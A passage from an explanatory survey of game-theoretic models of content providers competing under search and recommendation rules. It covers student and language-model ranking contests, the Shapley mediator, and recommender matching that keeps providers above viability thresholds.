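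Authors may also keep rewriting their pages indefinitely. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, prove that under the probability ranking principle, authors who keep making changes that improve their own payoff will eventually reach a pure equilibrium. But *The Search for Stability* (2023) gives each author an initial document and finds that the principle can then leave no pure equilibrium, which harms users in the long run. Stability can also conflict with fairness to providers, as the next section explains.

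### Contests between students

These ideas are hard to test on the real web because pages change for many reasons, search engines keep altering their formulas, and an outsider cannot tell which edits were responses to a ranking. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, therefore ran contests among 52 students on a university course. They used 31 queries, mostly commercial ones such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet", and ran eight rounds for each. Five students competed on each query, except one with six, and every student worked on three.

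The students wrote plain texts of up to 150 words and earned extra course credit for ranking high. Before the first round, they received a sample page relevant to the query. From the second round on, they saw how their rivals' pages had ranked in the previous round, but they never saw the ranking formula. They could copy parts of other pages, but a complete duplicate was ranked last.

Raifer and colleagues looked at pages that lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. On several measures, such as how many of the query's words a page used, these pages had moved towards the values of earlier winners, whether they started above or below those values.

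Imitation makes sense for an author who can see only past rankings. Suppose the author believes that there is a best number of times to repeat the query, and that pages rank lower the further they are from it. If a page with two repetitions loses to one with six, the best number must be more than two. The author should therefore move towards the winner, though only a little at a time if editing takes effort. Raifer and colleagues prove that this behaviour forms an equilibrium in which each author minimises their largest possible regret. The actual ranking formula was more complicated than these authors believe, but the students behaved much as the model predicts.

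The pattern was regular enough to help forecast winners. When the previous winner lost its place, a program using only data on how the other pages had changed, including whether they had become more like that winner, correctly labelled 88 percent of them as winners or losers. Labelling every page a loser would have been right 75 percent of the time.

The share of pages that judges considered relevant fell over the eight rounds. Raifer and colleagues take this as a sign of the harm that search engine optimisation does, but the contest's design may explain part of the fall. In the first two rounds, students mostly made small changes to the relevant sample page. From the second round, the formula rewarded moving away from that page, and some students did so by adding irrelevant material.

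The size of the reward also affected how authors edited their pages. At first even the losers earned some credit, and many of them changed little. From the fifth round only the top three earned credit, and keyword stuffing, which had been falling, began to rise.

A contest like this can isolate how authors respond to a ranking, which web data cannot do. It is a poor guide to how strongly real authors respond, because they must also consider income, reputation and existing readers, and can compete through links and design as well as text. The contest tested imitation among authors competing for the same searches. Because the students could not choose their topics, it did not test Ben Basat and colleagues' prediction that authors will neglect less popular ones.

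### Contests between language models

Testing each new ranking rule requires a new contest, which is slow and expensive to run with students. Language models make it cheap to run many contests, and real authors increasingly use them to write pages. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) first entered models against students who did not know they were competing with them. The contests covered 15 queries, and the models played in the last three of seven rounds. The researchers gave each model examples of past rankings and asked it to improve its page's rank while keeping the text very similar.

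In this small contest, the models gained slightly more places per round than the students did, and judges rated more of their pages relevant (80 percent against about 65). Writing quality depended on the instructions. Models given full ranked lists produced well-written pages more often than their student rivals (91 percent against 73), but models given pairs of pages did so less often (82 against 93).

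Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced all the students with language models. Their simulator, which they later renamed LEMSS, ran contests on 30 commercial queries for 30 rounds each. In one set, four copies of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, competed on each query. Each copy had instructions to act as a different person, such as a student or an English teacher. Mordo and colleagues compared the results with a seven-round student contest that used the same ranking formula.

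In both cases, each round's winning page came to resemble the previous round's winner more closely, and the competing pages grew more alike. The models' pages were more alike than the students'. Judges rated the models' top-ranked pages higher for quality (2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, against about 2.1 for the students') but slightly lower for relevance. If these patterns carried over to the web, users would find better-written but less varied results.

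Some of the sameness comes from the design, since every contestant on a query was a copy of the same model. The choice of model also made a large difference. When five copies of Google's Gemma 2 competed, only about half of their pages were distinct by the end. Telling Llama not to copy kept more of its pages distinct, but judges then rated the winners lower for quality and relevance in most rounds.

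Mordo and colleagues found that the ranking formula affected the contests less than the choice of model did. All three formulas they tried ranked pages by how well they matched the query, and none used the kind of randomness that Ben Basat and colleagues propose, so the finding may not mean that a search engine has little influence over variety.

Authors now also write for chatbots, which read several pages and cite some of them in an answer. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this by using a language model to rank pages. They first checked that rank was a reasonable proxy for visibility. When the same model wrote answers from the pages, it had ranked a cited page above an uncited one about 85 percent of the time.

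One simulation covered six areas, including shopping, news and debate, with 20 queries in each, and ran for 20 rounds. In each round, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages. A statistical model then picked the five features, out of 25, that best separated the top tenth of pages from the rest. These could include length, reading level or the number of citations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrote just under 30 percent of the losing pages to bring those features closer to the winners' average, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 separately judged the pages' quality.

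This design assumes imitation, so the simulation can show what imitation leads to but not whether authors would choose it. In all six areas, a page's resemblance to the winners became less correlated with its quality. For news, the correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.06. When Gao and colleagues had pages rewritten towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation for news fell by only about a third as much, and for shopping and debate it did not fall at all. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from chasing the ranking rather than from rewriting in general. However, the correlations were weak from the start, at about 0.2 or less.

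The pages did not clearly get worse, as their average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in shopping. They became little or no more similar to each other, although pages in the contests that Mordo and colleagues ran did grow more alike. One likely reason is that the rewriting model received numerical targets for a few features, whereas the earlier contestants could read the winning page and copy its text.

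## The Shapley mediator: a fair and stable rule for choosing whose item to show

Ben Basat and colleagues judged ranking rules by the pages authors would write under them. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, instead started from a list of requirements for a mediator, the term in this literature for the rule a platform uses to decide whose item each user sees. They proved that no mediator can meet all the requirements, then replaced one requirement and found that exactly one mediator meets the new list. They call it the Shapley mediator.

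### What a fair rule should do

The running example is an app that shows advertisements between stretches of ordinary content. Each provider picks one item from a limited set. A user's satisfaction with an item is a number from 0 to 1, and the platform knows all these numbers. When a user opens the app, the platform either shows one provider's item or leaves the slot empty. Providers earn one unit per display and have no production costs, so provider welfare is the expected number of displays.

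Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz define fairness to providers by four properties.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Null player | The platform never shows a user an item worth 0 to that user |
| Symmetry | Two items worth the same to a user have the same chance of display |
| User independence | Adding or removing other users does not change the chances for this one |
| Leader monotonicity | A user's best item has a higher chance than any item that is not the best |

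These four requirements are weak. A rule that showed the best item 51 percent of the time and a poor one 49 percent of the time would satisfy leader monotonicity, and none of the four sets a minimum for user welfare.

A rule is stable if the providers' game has a pure Nash equilibrium whatever the items, users and number of providers. It is complete if it always shows an item. Most recommenders are complete, including the myopic policy, here called the best-match rule, and softmax, which gives every item some chance of being shown that rises with its score.

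### Why no rule meets every requirement

Suppose two providers, A and B, can each offer any of three items to three users. The numbers below are one example of the pattern Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use in their proof.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Item 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Item 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Say A offers item 1 and B offers item 2. A fair and complete rule must show item 2 to user 1, who gets nothing from item 1, and item 1 to user 2, who gets nothing from item 2. User 3 prefers item 2, so the rule must show it to them with probability greater than one half. B therefore expects more than 1.5 of the three displays, so item 2 beats item 1. In the same way, item 3 beats item 2 and item 1 beats item 3, as in rock, paper, scissors.

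If both providers offer the same item, symmetry gives them at most 1.5 displays each. A provider with no more displays than its rival can always gain by switching to the item that beats the rival's, so no pair of choices is a pure equilibrium. The mediator can avoid this only by showing user 3 the two items equally often, which violates leader monotonicity because one item is worth twice as much as the other.

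The game has a mixed equilibrium in which all three items are equally likely, but stability requires a pure one. Leaving a fixed share of slots empty does not help, because the same argument applies to the remaining slots. The chance of an empty slot has to depend on how good the items are.

The cycle is possible here because each item appeals to two users to different degrees. When each page covers only one topic, Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that authors always settle under the probability ranking principle, which is also a best-match rule.

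### Deriving the display rule

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns together. Imagine the members joining one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the group's earnings rise on their arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of joining. For N members, where v is what a group can earn, member j receives

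φ(j) = (1/N!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(those before j, together with j) − v(those before j)].

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz apply the Shapley value to each user separately. The value of a group of providers is the user's satisfaction with the group's best item. Suppose A's item is worth 0.8 to a user and B's is worth 0.9. If A joins first, A adds 0.8 and B adds 0.1. If B joins first, B adds 0.9 and A adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. The Shapley mediator uses these as the probabilities of showing each item, and leaves the slot empty the remaining 10 percent of the time.

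A simple procedure gives the same probabilities. The platform draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1, then picks with equal chances among the items worth at least that much to the user. If no item qualifies, it shows nothing. In the example, the threshold falls below 0.8 with probability 0.8, and A and B then have equal chances, which gives them 0.4 each. The threshold falls between 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.1, in which case only B's item qualifies.

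With more providers, the platform sorts the items from worst to best for the user, with values s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_N and s₀ = 0. The item in position j then has probability

(s₁ − s₀)/N + (s₂ − s₁)/(N − 1) + … + (s_j − s_{j−1})/(N − j + 1).

For three items worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the probabilities are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62. The number of steps needed to calculate Shapley values from the definition grows exponentially with the number of members. The threshold procedure goes through the items only once, so it is fast enough to run whenever a user opens the app.

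In the rock, paper, scissors game, the Shapley mediator gives A and B equal expected displays whenever they offer different items. When A offers item 1 and B offers item 2, A expects 0.8 displays to user 2 and 0.2 to user 3, while B expects 0.4 to user 1 and 0.6 to user 3, so each expects 1.0 in total. If either copied the other's item, both would get 0.6, so any two different items form a pure equilibrium. In these equilibria, one slot in three stays empty on average.

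### How the rule changes a provider's choice

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use another small game to show the effect on users. Provider 1 can offer item A or item B, and provider 2 has only one item.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1's item A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Provider 1's item B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Provider 2's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Under the best-match rule, item A wins users 2 and 3, while item B wins only user 3. Item A is worth only 0.2 to user 3, but the rival item is worth even less, 0.1. Provider 1 offers A because it wins more users, and the users get a total of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2. If provider 1 had offered B, they would have got 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6.

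Under the Shapley mediator, a provider gets few displays from a narrow win and still gets some from a near miss. With item B, provider 1 expects 0.4 displays from user 1, 0.35 from user 2 and 0.85 from user 3, a total of 1.6. With item A, it expects 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.7. Provider 1 therefore switches to B, and users get 2.145. This is still below 2.6 because the platform sometimes shows the second-best item or nothing, but the benefit of the better catalogue outweighs this loss.

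As with the random ranking rule for search, an A/B test would have made the Shapley mediator look worse, because while provider 1 still offers A, users get only 1.575, compared with 2 under the best-match rule. Provider 1 is also worse off under the Shapley mediator, since its expected displays fall from 2 to 1.6, while provider 2 gets 1 under both rules.

### Why the providers settle

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that the Shapley mediator is stable by showing that the game has an exact potential. This is a single number, calculated from everyone's choices, that changes by exactly as much as a provider's payoff whenever that provider alone switches items. Every switch that benefits a provider therefore raises the potential. Because there are only finitely many combinations of items, the potential cannot keep rising, so the providers must end up in a pure equilibrium.

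The potential comes from cutting each user's scale of satisfaction into slices at the values of the available items. An item worth 0.8 covers every slice up to 0.8, and the providers whose items cover a slice share its width equally. A provider's shares across all slices add up to the probability that its item is shown. Each share depends only on how many other providers' items cover the slice, just as a driver's delay on a road depends on how many others use it. Economists have known since the 1970s that such "congestion games" have pure equilibria.

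A slice of width w with k claimants adds w(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) to the potential. A provider who becomes the kth claimant raises the potential by w/k, which is also that provider's share. In the last example, when provider 1 switches from item A to item B, the potential rises from 2.5 to 3.4 and provider 1's payoff rises from 0.7 to 1.6, both increases of 0.9.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also prove that the Shapley mediator is the only rule that is fair, stable and efficient. Efficiency, which replaces completeness in this result, requires the chance of showing something to equal the user's satisfaction with the best item on offer.

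Fairness and efficiency alone would allow other rules. For example, a platform could show the best item with a probability equal to its value and otherwise show nothing. A user with items worth 0.8 and 0.9 would get 0.81 on average, slightly more than the 0.77 under the Shapley mediator. But in the rock, paper, scissors game this rule gives the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.8, so the providers again keep switching strategies in response to each other. The proof shows that any departure from the Shapley probabilities creates a similar cycle in some game, first for two providers and then, step by step, for any number.

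### What providers and users can lose

A pure equilibrium can still leave providers with fewer displays than they could have had. Suppose two providers serve two users, and each can offer either a specialised item worth 1 to one user and 0 to the other, or a general item worth 2/3 to both. If both offer the general item, each expects 2/3 of a display. A provider who switched to a specialised item would still expect 2/3, with 1/3 from sharing the first 2/3 of that user's scale and 1/3 from having the rest alone. Neither gains by switching, so they can remain at 4/3 displays in total, although two different specialised items would give them 2. The price of anarchy for providers is therefore 1.5.

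With N providers it is at most (2N − 1)/N, which is 1.5 for two, 1.9 for ten and always below 2. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an extra item improves a user's best option less when there are already many items. The bound compares an equilibrium with the best outcome under the Shapley mediator itself, so it does not count the displays that a complete rule would have given providers in the slots the platform leaves empty.

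The loss to users depends on what an empty slot is worth. If it is worth 0, there is no limit on the ratio between what users get under the best-match rule and what they get under the Shapley mediator. For example, if there is one user and one provider whose only item is worth 0.1, the best-match rule always shows it, so the user gets 0.1. The Shapley mediator shows it a tenth of the time, so the user gets 0.01, and the ratio is 10. With an item worth 0.01, the ratio would be 100. Strategic behavior doesn't cause this loss, because the provider has no choice to make.

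The best-match rule can fail just as badly as the Shapley mediator, which does worst when every item on offer is weak. The best-match rule does worst when providers can win more users by offering less valuable items. Suppose provider 1 can offer an item worth 1 to one user and nothing to another, or an item worth 0.02 to both, while provider 2's only item is worth 0.01 to both. Under the best-match rule, provider 1 offers the second item because it wins both users, who get a total of 0.04 when 1.01 was available. Under the Shapley mediator, provider 1 earns 0.995 from the first item and 0.03 from the second, so it offers the first, and users get a total of about 0.995.

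Stability does not always help users either. In the rock, paper, scissors game, users get 1.36 in the Shapley mediator's equilibrium. Under the best-match rule, they would get 1.73 on average in a mixed equilibrium where providers choose at random.

The case for the Shapley mediator is stronger when an empty slot is worth 1, as it might be when the items are advertisements that interrupt something the user wants. Users would then do best if the app never showed an advertisement, but the providers would earn nothing. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that users get at least a quarter of the most they could get, and their numerical calculations for up to 50,000 providers put the loss at no more than a factor of 1.76. The threshold procedure shows why the loss is limited. An item that appears is worth at least the threshold, so if the best item is worth x, the user gets at least x²/2 from items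 and 1 − x from empty slots, a total of at least 1/2. The best-match rule has no such limit, since it fills every slot even when all the advertisements are nearly worthless.

A video feed is closer to the first case, because an empty slot is wasted. With a large catalogue, the rule would rarely leave a slot empty, but it would still spread exposure widely. If a user's satisfaction with a very large number of videos were distributed evenly from 0 to 1, the videos shown would give an average satisfaction of 0.75, although one that would give almost 1 was available.

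The Shapley mediator also needs more information than the best-match rule, which only has to identify each user's favourite item. The platform must know whether the favourite is worth 0.4 or 0.8, because this determines how often the slot stays empty. The fairness properties also apply to accounts, and one provider could open several. If the provider with the 0.8 item offered it from two accounts, their combined chance against the 0.9 item would rise from 0.40 to 0.53. The proofs do not cover this case because they assume a fixed set of providers, though they do allow each provider to offer several items aimed at different users.

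### Spreading providers along a line

The requirements that led to the Shapley mediator did not include user welfare, but Ben-Porat, Tennenholtz and two co-authors soon made it the main goal of another design, which leaves no slot empty. Their paper, *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (Ben-Porat, Goren and colleagues, 2018), places blogs on a line like Hotelling's street, where a position might stand for the mix of news and longer articles. Users' preferred mixes are spread evenly along the line from 0 to 1, and a user's loss is the distance to the blog that the platform shows.

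If the platform always shows the nearest blog, two providers both move to the middle, and the average distance from a user to the blog shown is 1/4. Blogs at 1/4 and 3/4 would halve it to 1/8. With three providers there is no pure equilibrium. With four or more there is at least one pure equilibrium, but the average distance can be up to twice the minimum.

A platform could assign each provider a position and send no readers to anyone who disobeyed. That would produce the ideal arrangement, but it could serve users badly if some providers were unable to comply. If one blog were exactly in its assigned position and the rest were very slightly off, every user would have to read that one blog. Ben-Porat and colleagues measure this danger by a rule's intervention cost, which is the most the rule can increase the average distance between users and the blogs they are shown, compared with showing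 each user the nearest blog, over all the positions providers might take.

Their alternative also sets target positions but penalises providers less harshly. For four blogs, the targets are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. When a user's taste falls between two neighbouring targets, the platform shows the nearest blog outside that gap, even if one inside it is closer. If all the blogs outside the gap are on one side, the platform occasionally shows a blog at random instead. A provider inside a gap therefore gets few or no readers from that gap, and does better on a target.

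With three or more providers, the only pure equilibrium has one blog on each target. Every user then sees the nearest blog, and with four blogs the average distance between a user and that blog is 1/16, the lowest possible. The platform sends users away from the nearest blog only if providers move off the targets. For 100 providers, the intervention cost is about 0.02, compared with at least 0.49 for the rule that dictates providers' positions.

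A rule is neutral if two providers who swap positions also swap payoffs. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if a neutral rule has a pure equilibrium with two providers, it has one in which both choose the same position. Under their own rule, both blogs could settle at 1/4, which leaves users an average of 5/16 away, further than if both were in the middle. Always breaking ties in favour of the same provider would prevent them from settling at the same position, but it would treat the two unequally.

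The design is also hard to apply to a real catalogue, where tastes vary in many ways at once. Ben-Porat and colleagues extend it to users spread unevenly along the line. The equilibrium is still unique, but the intervention cost is higher.

### How long providers take to settle

An equilibrium is of little use if providers take too long to reach it. In *Content Provider Dynamics and Coordination in Recommendation Ecosystems*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2020) returned to the best-match rule in a simpler setting, where each provider covers one topic. Providers differ in how well they write on each topic and in how much they earn per reader. They switch one at a time, in any order, to any topic that earns them more.

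The providers always reach a pure equilibrium if those who write better on a topic also earn at least as much per reader there. Without this condition, they can cycle. The game has no exact potential, so the proof rules out cycles directly. If providers returned to an earlier arrangement, the best quality available on each topic would have to stay the same throughout the cycle, and every provider who moved would be joining others tied for best. So for each topic someone joins, someone must also leave it for a topic that offers a newcomer strictly more, which cannot continue forever because the number of topics is finite.

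With P providers and T topics, some games allow sequences of at least ((T − 2)/P + 1)^P moves, which is 11^10, or about 26 billion, for 10 providers and 102 topics. The slowest sequences work like a car's odometer. The weakest provider moves through the topics one by one until a stronger provider takes over its current topic, then retreats to a fallback topic and starts again. A still stronger provider interrupts the second in the same way, so each extra provider multiplies the number of moves. Ben-Porat and colleagues list 48 successive moves for just three providers and five topics.

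This is a worst case, and providers may well do better. The earlier search paper by Ben-Porat and colleagues considers a case with as many authors as topics, no two topics equally popular and no ties in quality. If the authors take turns and each picks the best topic available, the number of moves grows at most with the square of the number of authors. In the published conference reviews of *Content Provider Dynamics and Coordination in Recommendation Ecosystems*, one reviewer asked why providers would settle for any improving move instead of making the best one, and whether they might instead cover several topics and see which did well.

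Another reviewer objected that user welfare plays no part in the main results. This omission matters because a game can have some equilibria that are good for users and others that are bad. In one example from the paper, 60 percent of readers want topic 1 and 40 percent want topic 2. Provider A would write posts of quality 1 on topic 1, B would write posts of quality 2/3, and either would write posts of quality 1/3 on topic 2. But a reader of topic 2 is worth 1 to either provider, while a reader of topic 1 is worth 1/3 to A and 1/5 to B. In one equilibrium, A covers topic 1 and B covers topic 2, and the average quality for readers is 0.73. In another, both cover topic 2, and the average is 0.13 because most readers find nothing on their topic. A earns 0.2 in that equilibrium and would earn the same from topic 1, so A has no reason to switch.

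Ben-Porat and colleagues suggest that the platform recommend topics to providers based on what they have already written, much as it recommends items to users. They give an algorithm that finds an equilibrium quickly, in a number of steps that grows at most as P^2.5 × T. Once providers follow its suggestions, none can gain by being the only one to change topic. However, the algorithm may find a bad equilibrium, and they left open how to compute the best one. The algorithm also requires the platform to know how well each provider would write on topics they have never tried.

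A platform can also change the incentives by adding items of its own. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024) proves that this can guarantee a pure equilibrium, and that providers who keep making their best available move will reach the highest possible welfare. The platform has to at most double the number of documents. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) presents ways of varying search results that guarantee a pure equilibrium. None of the models in this section lets a provider leave, however little exposure the platform gives them.

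## Keeping providers on the platform: matching under viability thresholds

In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied platforms that providers can leave. Each provider has a viability threshold, the minimum engagement it needs in a period to stay. A provider that falls short leaves for good, and the platform can no longer show its items to the people who liked them most. Providers in this model make no other choice, so the outcome depends on how the platform divides exposure among them.

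### Six users and three providers

In the smallest example, three providers, A, B and C, each need two viewers per period, and six users each watch one provider. A user gets 2 from a provider who matches their taste exactly, less from one further from it, and 0 from one too far away. Users 3 and 5 are each almost halfway between two providers and slightly prefer one of them, a preference measured by the small number ε.

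| | Myopic policy, first period | Myopic policy, later periods | Users 3 and 5 moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 from A | 2 from A | 2 from A |
| User 2 | 2 from A | 2 from A | 2 from A |
| User 3 | 1 + ε from A | 1 + ε from A | 1 − ε from B |
| User 4 | 2 from B | 2 from B | 2 from B |
| User 5 | 1 + ε from B | 1 + ε from B | 1 − ε from C |
| User 6 | 2 from C | 0 from B | 2 from C |
| Total | 10 + 2ε | 8 + 2ε | 10 − 2ε |

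The myopic policy shows everyone their favourite provider. C then has only one viewer and leaves, so user 6 gets nothing from the second period on. If the platform moves users 3 and 5 to their second choices, all three providers stay. With ε = 0.1, the myopic policy gives users 10.2 in the first period and 8.2 in each later one. The other policy gives them 9.8 in every period, so its total is higher after two periods.

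Moving only user 5 would save C but leave B with one viewer, so user 3 has to move as well. The platform could instead send user 3 to C and leave user 5 with B. All the providers would survive, but user 3 would get nothing and the total would be 9 + ε.

Mladenov and colleagues describe the extra viewers as a subsidy to C and B. The platform subsidises a provider only if users as a whole gain from keeping it, and the provider doesn't have to make better items in return. The Shapley mediator also shows people items that are not their favourites, but in order to treat providers fairly.

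### Choosing which providers to keep

The platform has to choose which providers to keep and whom to show each user. Let n(q) be the number of requests of type q in a period, r(q,c) the value of provider c to the user who makes such a request, and ν(c) the provider's threshold. The platform chooses π(q,c), the share of those requests that it sends to c, and y(c), which is 1 if it keeps the provider and 0 if not. It maximises

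the sum, over all q and c, of n(q) × π(q,c) × r(q,c)

under these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| For each q, the shares π(q,c) add up to 1 | Every request gets a recommendation |
| π(q,c) ≤ y(c) | The platform recommends only providers it keeps |
| For each c, the sum of n(q) × π(q,c) is at least ν(c) × y(c) | Every provider it keeps reaches the threshold |
| y(c) is 0 or 1 | A provider stays or leaves |

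A matching that meets these constraints can be repeated indefinitely, because no provider it uses will leave. If the same number of requests of each type arrives every period, no policy that changes over time can achieve a higher long-run average.

With 50 providers, there are about a million billion possible sets of providers to keep. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Mladenov and colleagues compare the problem to facility location, in which a firm decides which warehouses to open and which customers each should serve. When all thresholds are zero, the problem is easy because the platform can keep every provider and use the myopic policy, yet they base the hardness claim on this case.

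Suppose every provider needs three viewers to stay on the platform and appeals to exactly three users. The platform can please everyone only if it finds a set of providers whose audiences do not overlap and together include every user. This is the exact cover problem, which is NP-hard.

Once the platform has chosen a set of providers, it can find the best matching quickly by solving a linear programme. It can therefore build the set by adding providers one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises welfare most. An extra provider helps less when there are already many, and Mladenov and colleagues use this to prove that an efficient method can achieve at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the best possible welfare.

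Another approach lets y(c) take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose three providers each need two viewers, and each of three users likes a different pair of providers. The relaxed problem allows the platform to half keep all three providers. Each then needs only one viewer's worth of requests, which it gets by taking half the requests of each of the two users who like it. Every user is satisfied, for a total of 3 at one unit each. But three users can sustain only one fully kept provider, so the true maximum is 2. The software must therefore round the fractions to 0 or 1. In early tests, rounding served users about as well as adding providers one at a time and ran faster, so Mladenov and colleagues used it in their main simulations.

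### Simulated departures

The first simulations had 50 providers, about 4,500 users and a threshold of 80 viewers per provider. Keeping every provider would take 4,000 views, almost nine-tenths of the total. Mladenov and colleagues measured welfare as the negative of the distance between a user's taste and the provider shown, so the maximum was 0.

When topics were equally popular, the myopic policy ended with 43.8 providers on average and a welfare of −2.41, while the long-run matching ended with 48.0 providers and a welfare of −1.23. In a skewed version, most users liked a few popular topics, while niche topics had small but loyal audiences. There, the myopic policy kept 34.4 providers and welfare fell to −5.68. The long-run matching kept 42.0 providers and had a welfare of −3.40, closing 40 percent of the gap between the myopic policy and a perfect match for everyone.

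Two further simulations based users' tastes on real data. One used MovieLens ratings, with 1,000 users and 250 films, each treated as a provider. The other used Twitter follower lists from 2010, with 566 users and 300 popular accounts as providers. Both set the viability threshold at 10 viewers, so at most 100 films or 56 accounts could survive. In both, the long-run matching kept more providers than the myopic policy and left users better off on average, though Mladenov and colleagues reported these results only in graphs.

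These tests still simulated the departures, since films don't leave MovieLens for lack of viewers. The MovieLens model also estimated how likely people were to watch a film without accounting for how highly they rated it, so its measure of welfare is closer to engagement.

Adding randomness was not enough to keep providers. In Mladenov and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, a softmax policy did worse than the myopic policy, probably because it spread exposure so thinly that many providers fell just short of the threshold.

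### Who loses from a subsidy

The total can rise even when one person loses a lot. In a second example from Mladenov and colleagues, nine users each get ε from provider B, who needs ten viewers to stay on the platform. A tenth user gets 8ε less from B than from their favourite, A. Sending that user to B keeps B on the platform, so the other nine gain 9ε and the total rises by ε. If ε = 0.1, the tenth user loses 0.8 and the other nine gain 0.1 each.

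Mladenov and colleagues call such a loss regret. They measure it against what a user would get if the platform kept all of that user's favourite providers, regardless of the effect on everyone else. They ran simulations with 50 providers, about 900 users, four recommendations per user in each period and a viability threshold of nine viewers. The table shows how the results changed with the weight given to extra recommendations. At a weight of 0.51, for example, a second good recommendation is worth about half as much as the first, and a third about a quarter.

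| Weight | Average welfare, myopic / long-run | Maximum regret, myopic / long-run | Surviving providers, myopic / long-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48.6 / 63.6 | 36.6 / 37.9 | 11.8 / 34.2 |
| 0.51 | 23.1 / 30.4 | 17.4 / 14.2 | 11.8 / 44.8 |
| 0.1 | 13.5 / 18.0 | 10.2 / 7.2 | 11.8 / 47.2 |

When all four recommendations counted equally, the largest individual loss was slightly higher under the long-run matching, though the difference was within the variation between runs. At weights of 0.75 or below, the long-run matching improved average welfare and reduced the largest loss. Subsidies harm users less at these weights because the platform can put a struggling provider in the third or fourth slot, where a weaker match matters little.

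Some of the users who lost value had been among the best served under the myopic policy. To protect such users, a platform can subtract a penalty for the largest regret from the total it maximises, though this lowers average welfare somewhat.

### What the platform has to know

The matching requires the platform to know how much each user values each provider. *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) relaxes this assumption. In its model, the platform knows the thresholds but has to learn users' tastes from their responses, and a provider may leave before the platform learns how much users value it.

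Their examples show why no simple rule works, even when the platform knows users' tastes. Suppose a site has 100 visits a month and two bloggers, A and B. Each visitor gets a value of 1 from the blogger they prefer and 0 from the other. A needs 10 visits a month to stay, and B needs 60. If half the visitors prefer each blogger, the platform can keep B by sending B about ten of A's readers, for a total value of about 90. Otherwise B leaves and the total falls to 50. But if only 10 visitors prefer B, keeping B means sending B 50 people who would rather read A. The total is then 50, compared with 90 if B leaves.

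Random variation in visits can also drive out a provider who usually has enough readers. If both bloggers need 40 visits and each expects 50, there is a 3.5 percent chance each month that one of them falls short. Over 200 months, the myopic policy is almost certain to lose one. The matching method of Mladenov and colleagues does not account for this risk because it assumes a constant number of requests, although they suggest raising the thresholds to leave a margin of safety.

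Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that a platform that never subsidises providers, or always keeps all of them, can lose a fixed share of the available welfare however long it runs. Under certain conditions, their own algorithm's average loss per visit shrinks roughly with the inverse cube root of the number of visits, so eight times as many visits roughly halve the loss. But if providers keep their thresholds private, every algorithm has a lasting loss in some cases.

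The platform could ask providers how many viewers they need. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Recommender Ecosystems*, point out that this gives providers a reason to exaggerate, though not by so much that the platform drops them. The six-user example shows both effects. Suppose A claims to need four viewers instead of two. Six users can no longer support all three providers, so the platform does best to keep A and B. It gives A users 1, 2 and 3, and adds user 6, who gets nothing from either provider, to reach four. A doubles its audience, C has to leave, and the users' total is 8 + 2ε instead of 10 − 2ε. If A claimed to need five, the platform would drop it, because keeping B and C would give users a total of 6, while keeping A alone would give them only 5 + ε.

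Boutilier and colleagues also note that the basic model leaves out rival platforms. A provider with a good offer elsewhere could demand more exposure in return for staying, and the platform would find it hard to tell a real threshold from a bargaining position.

### When users leave too

The model in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets users leave as well as providers. The paper cites a study of the streaming service Twitch, which found that after a star left, people made and watched fewer streams in the star's categories, and smaller providers of similar content put in less effort even though they had lost a competitor. The finding suggests that one departure can lead to others, though it doesn't show that providers have fixed thresholds.

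In their model, the platform shows each user a set number of providers, and the user leaves if even one of them is a poor match. The myopic policy can empty the platform under these rules. In a small version of one of their examples, three providers each need four viewers, and six users must each see two acceptable providers.

| Users | Acceptable providers | Myopic policy shows | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
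| Two users | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| Two users | B and C | B and C | B and C |
| One user | All, with B best and C worst | A and B | A and C |
| One user | All, with B best and A worst | B and C | A and C |

The myopic policy gives B six viewers, but A and C get only three each and leave. With one provider left, the platform cannot show anyone two providers, so every user leaves too. Under the alternative, each provider gets exactly four viewers and everyone stays.

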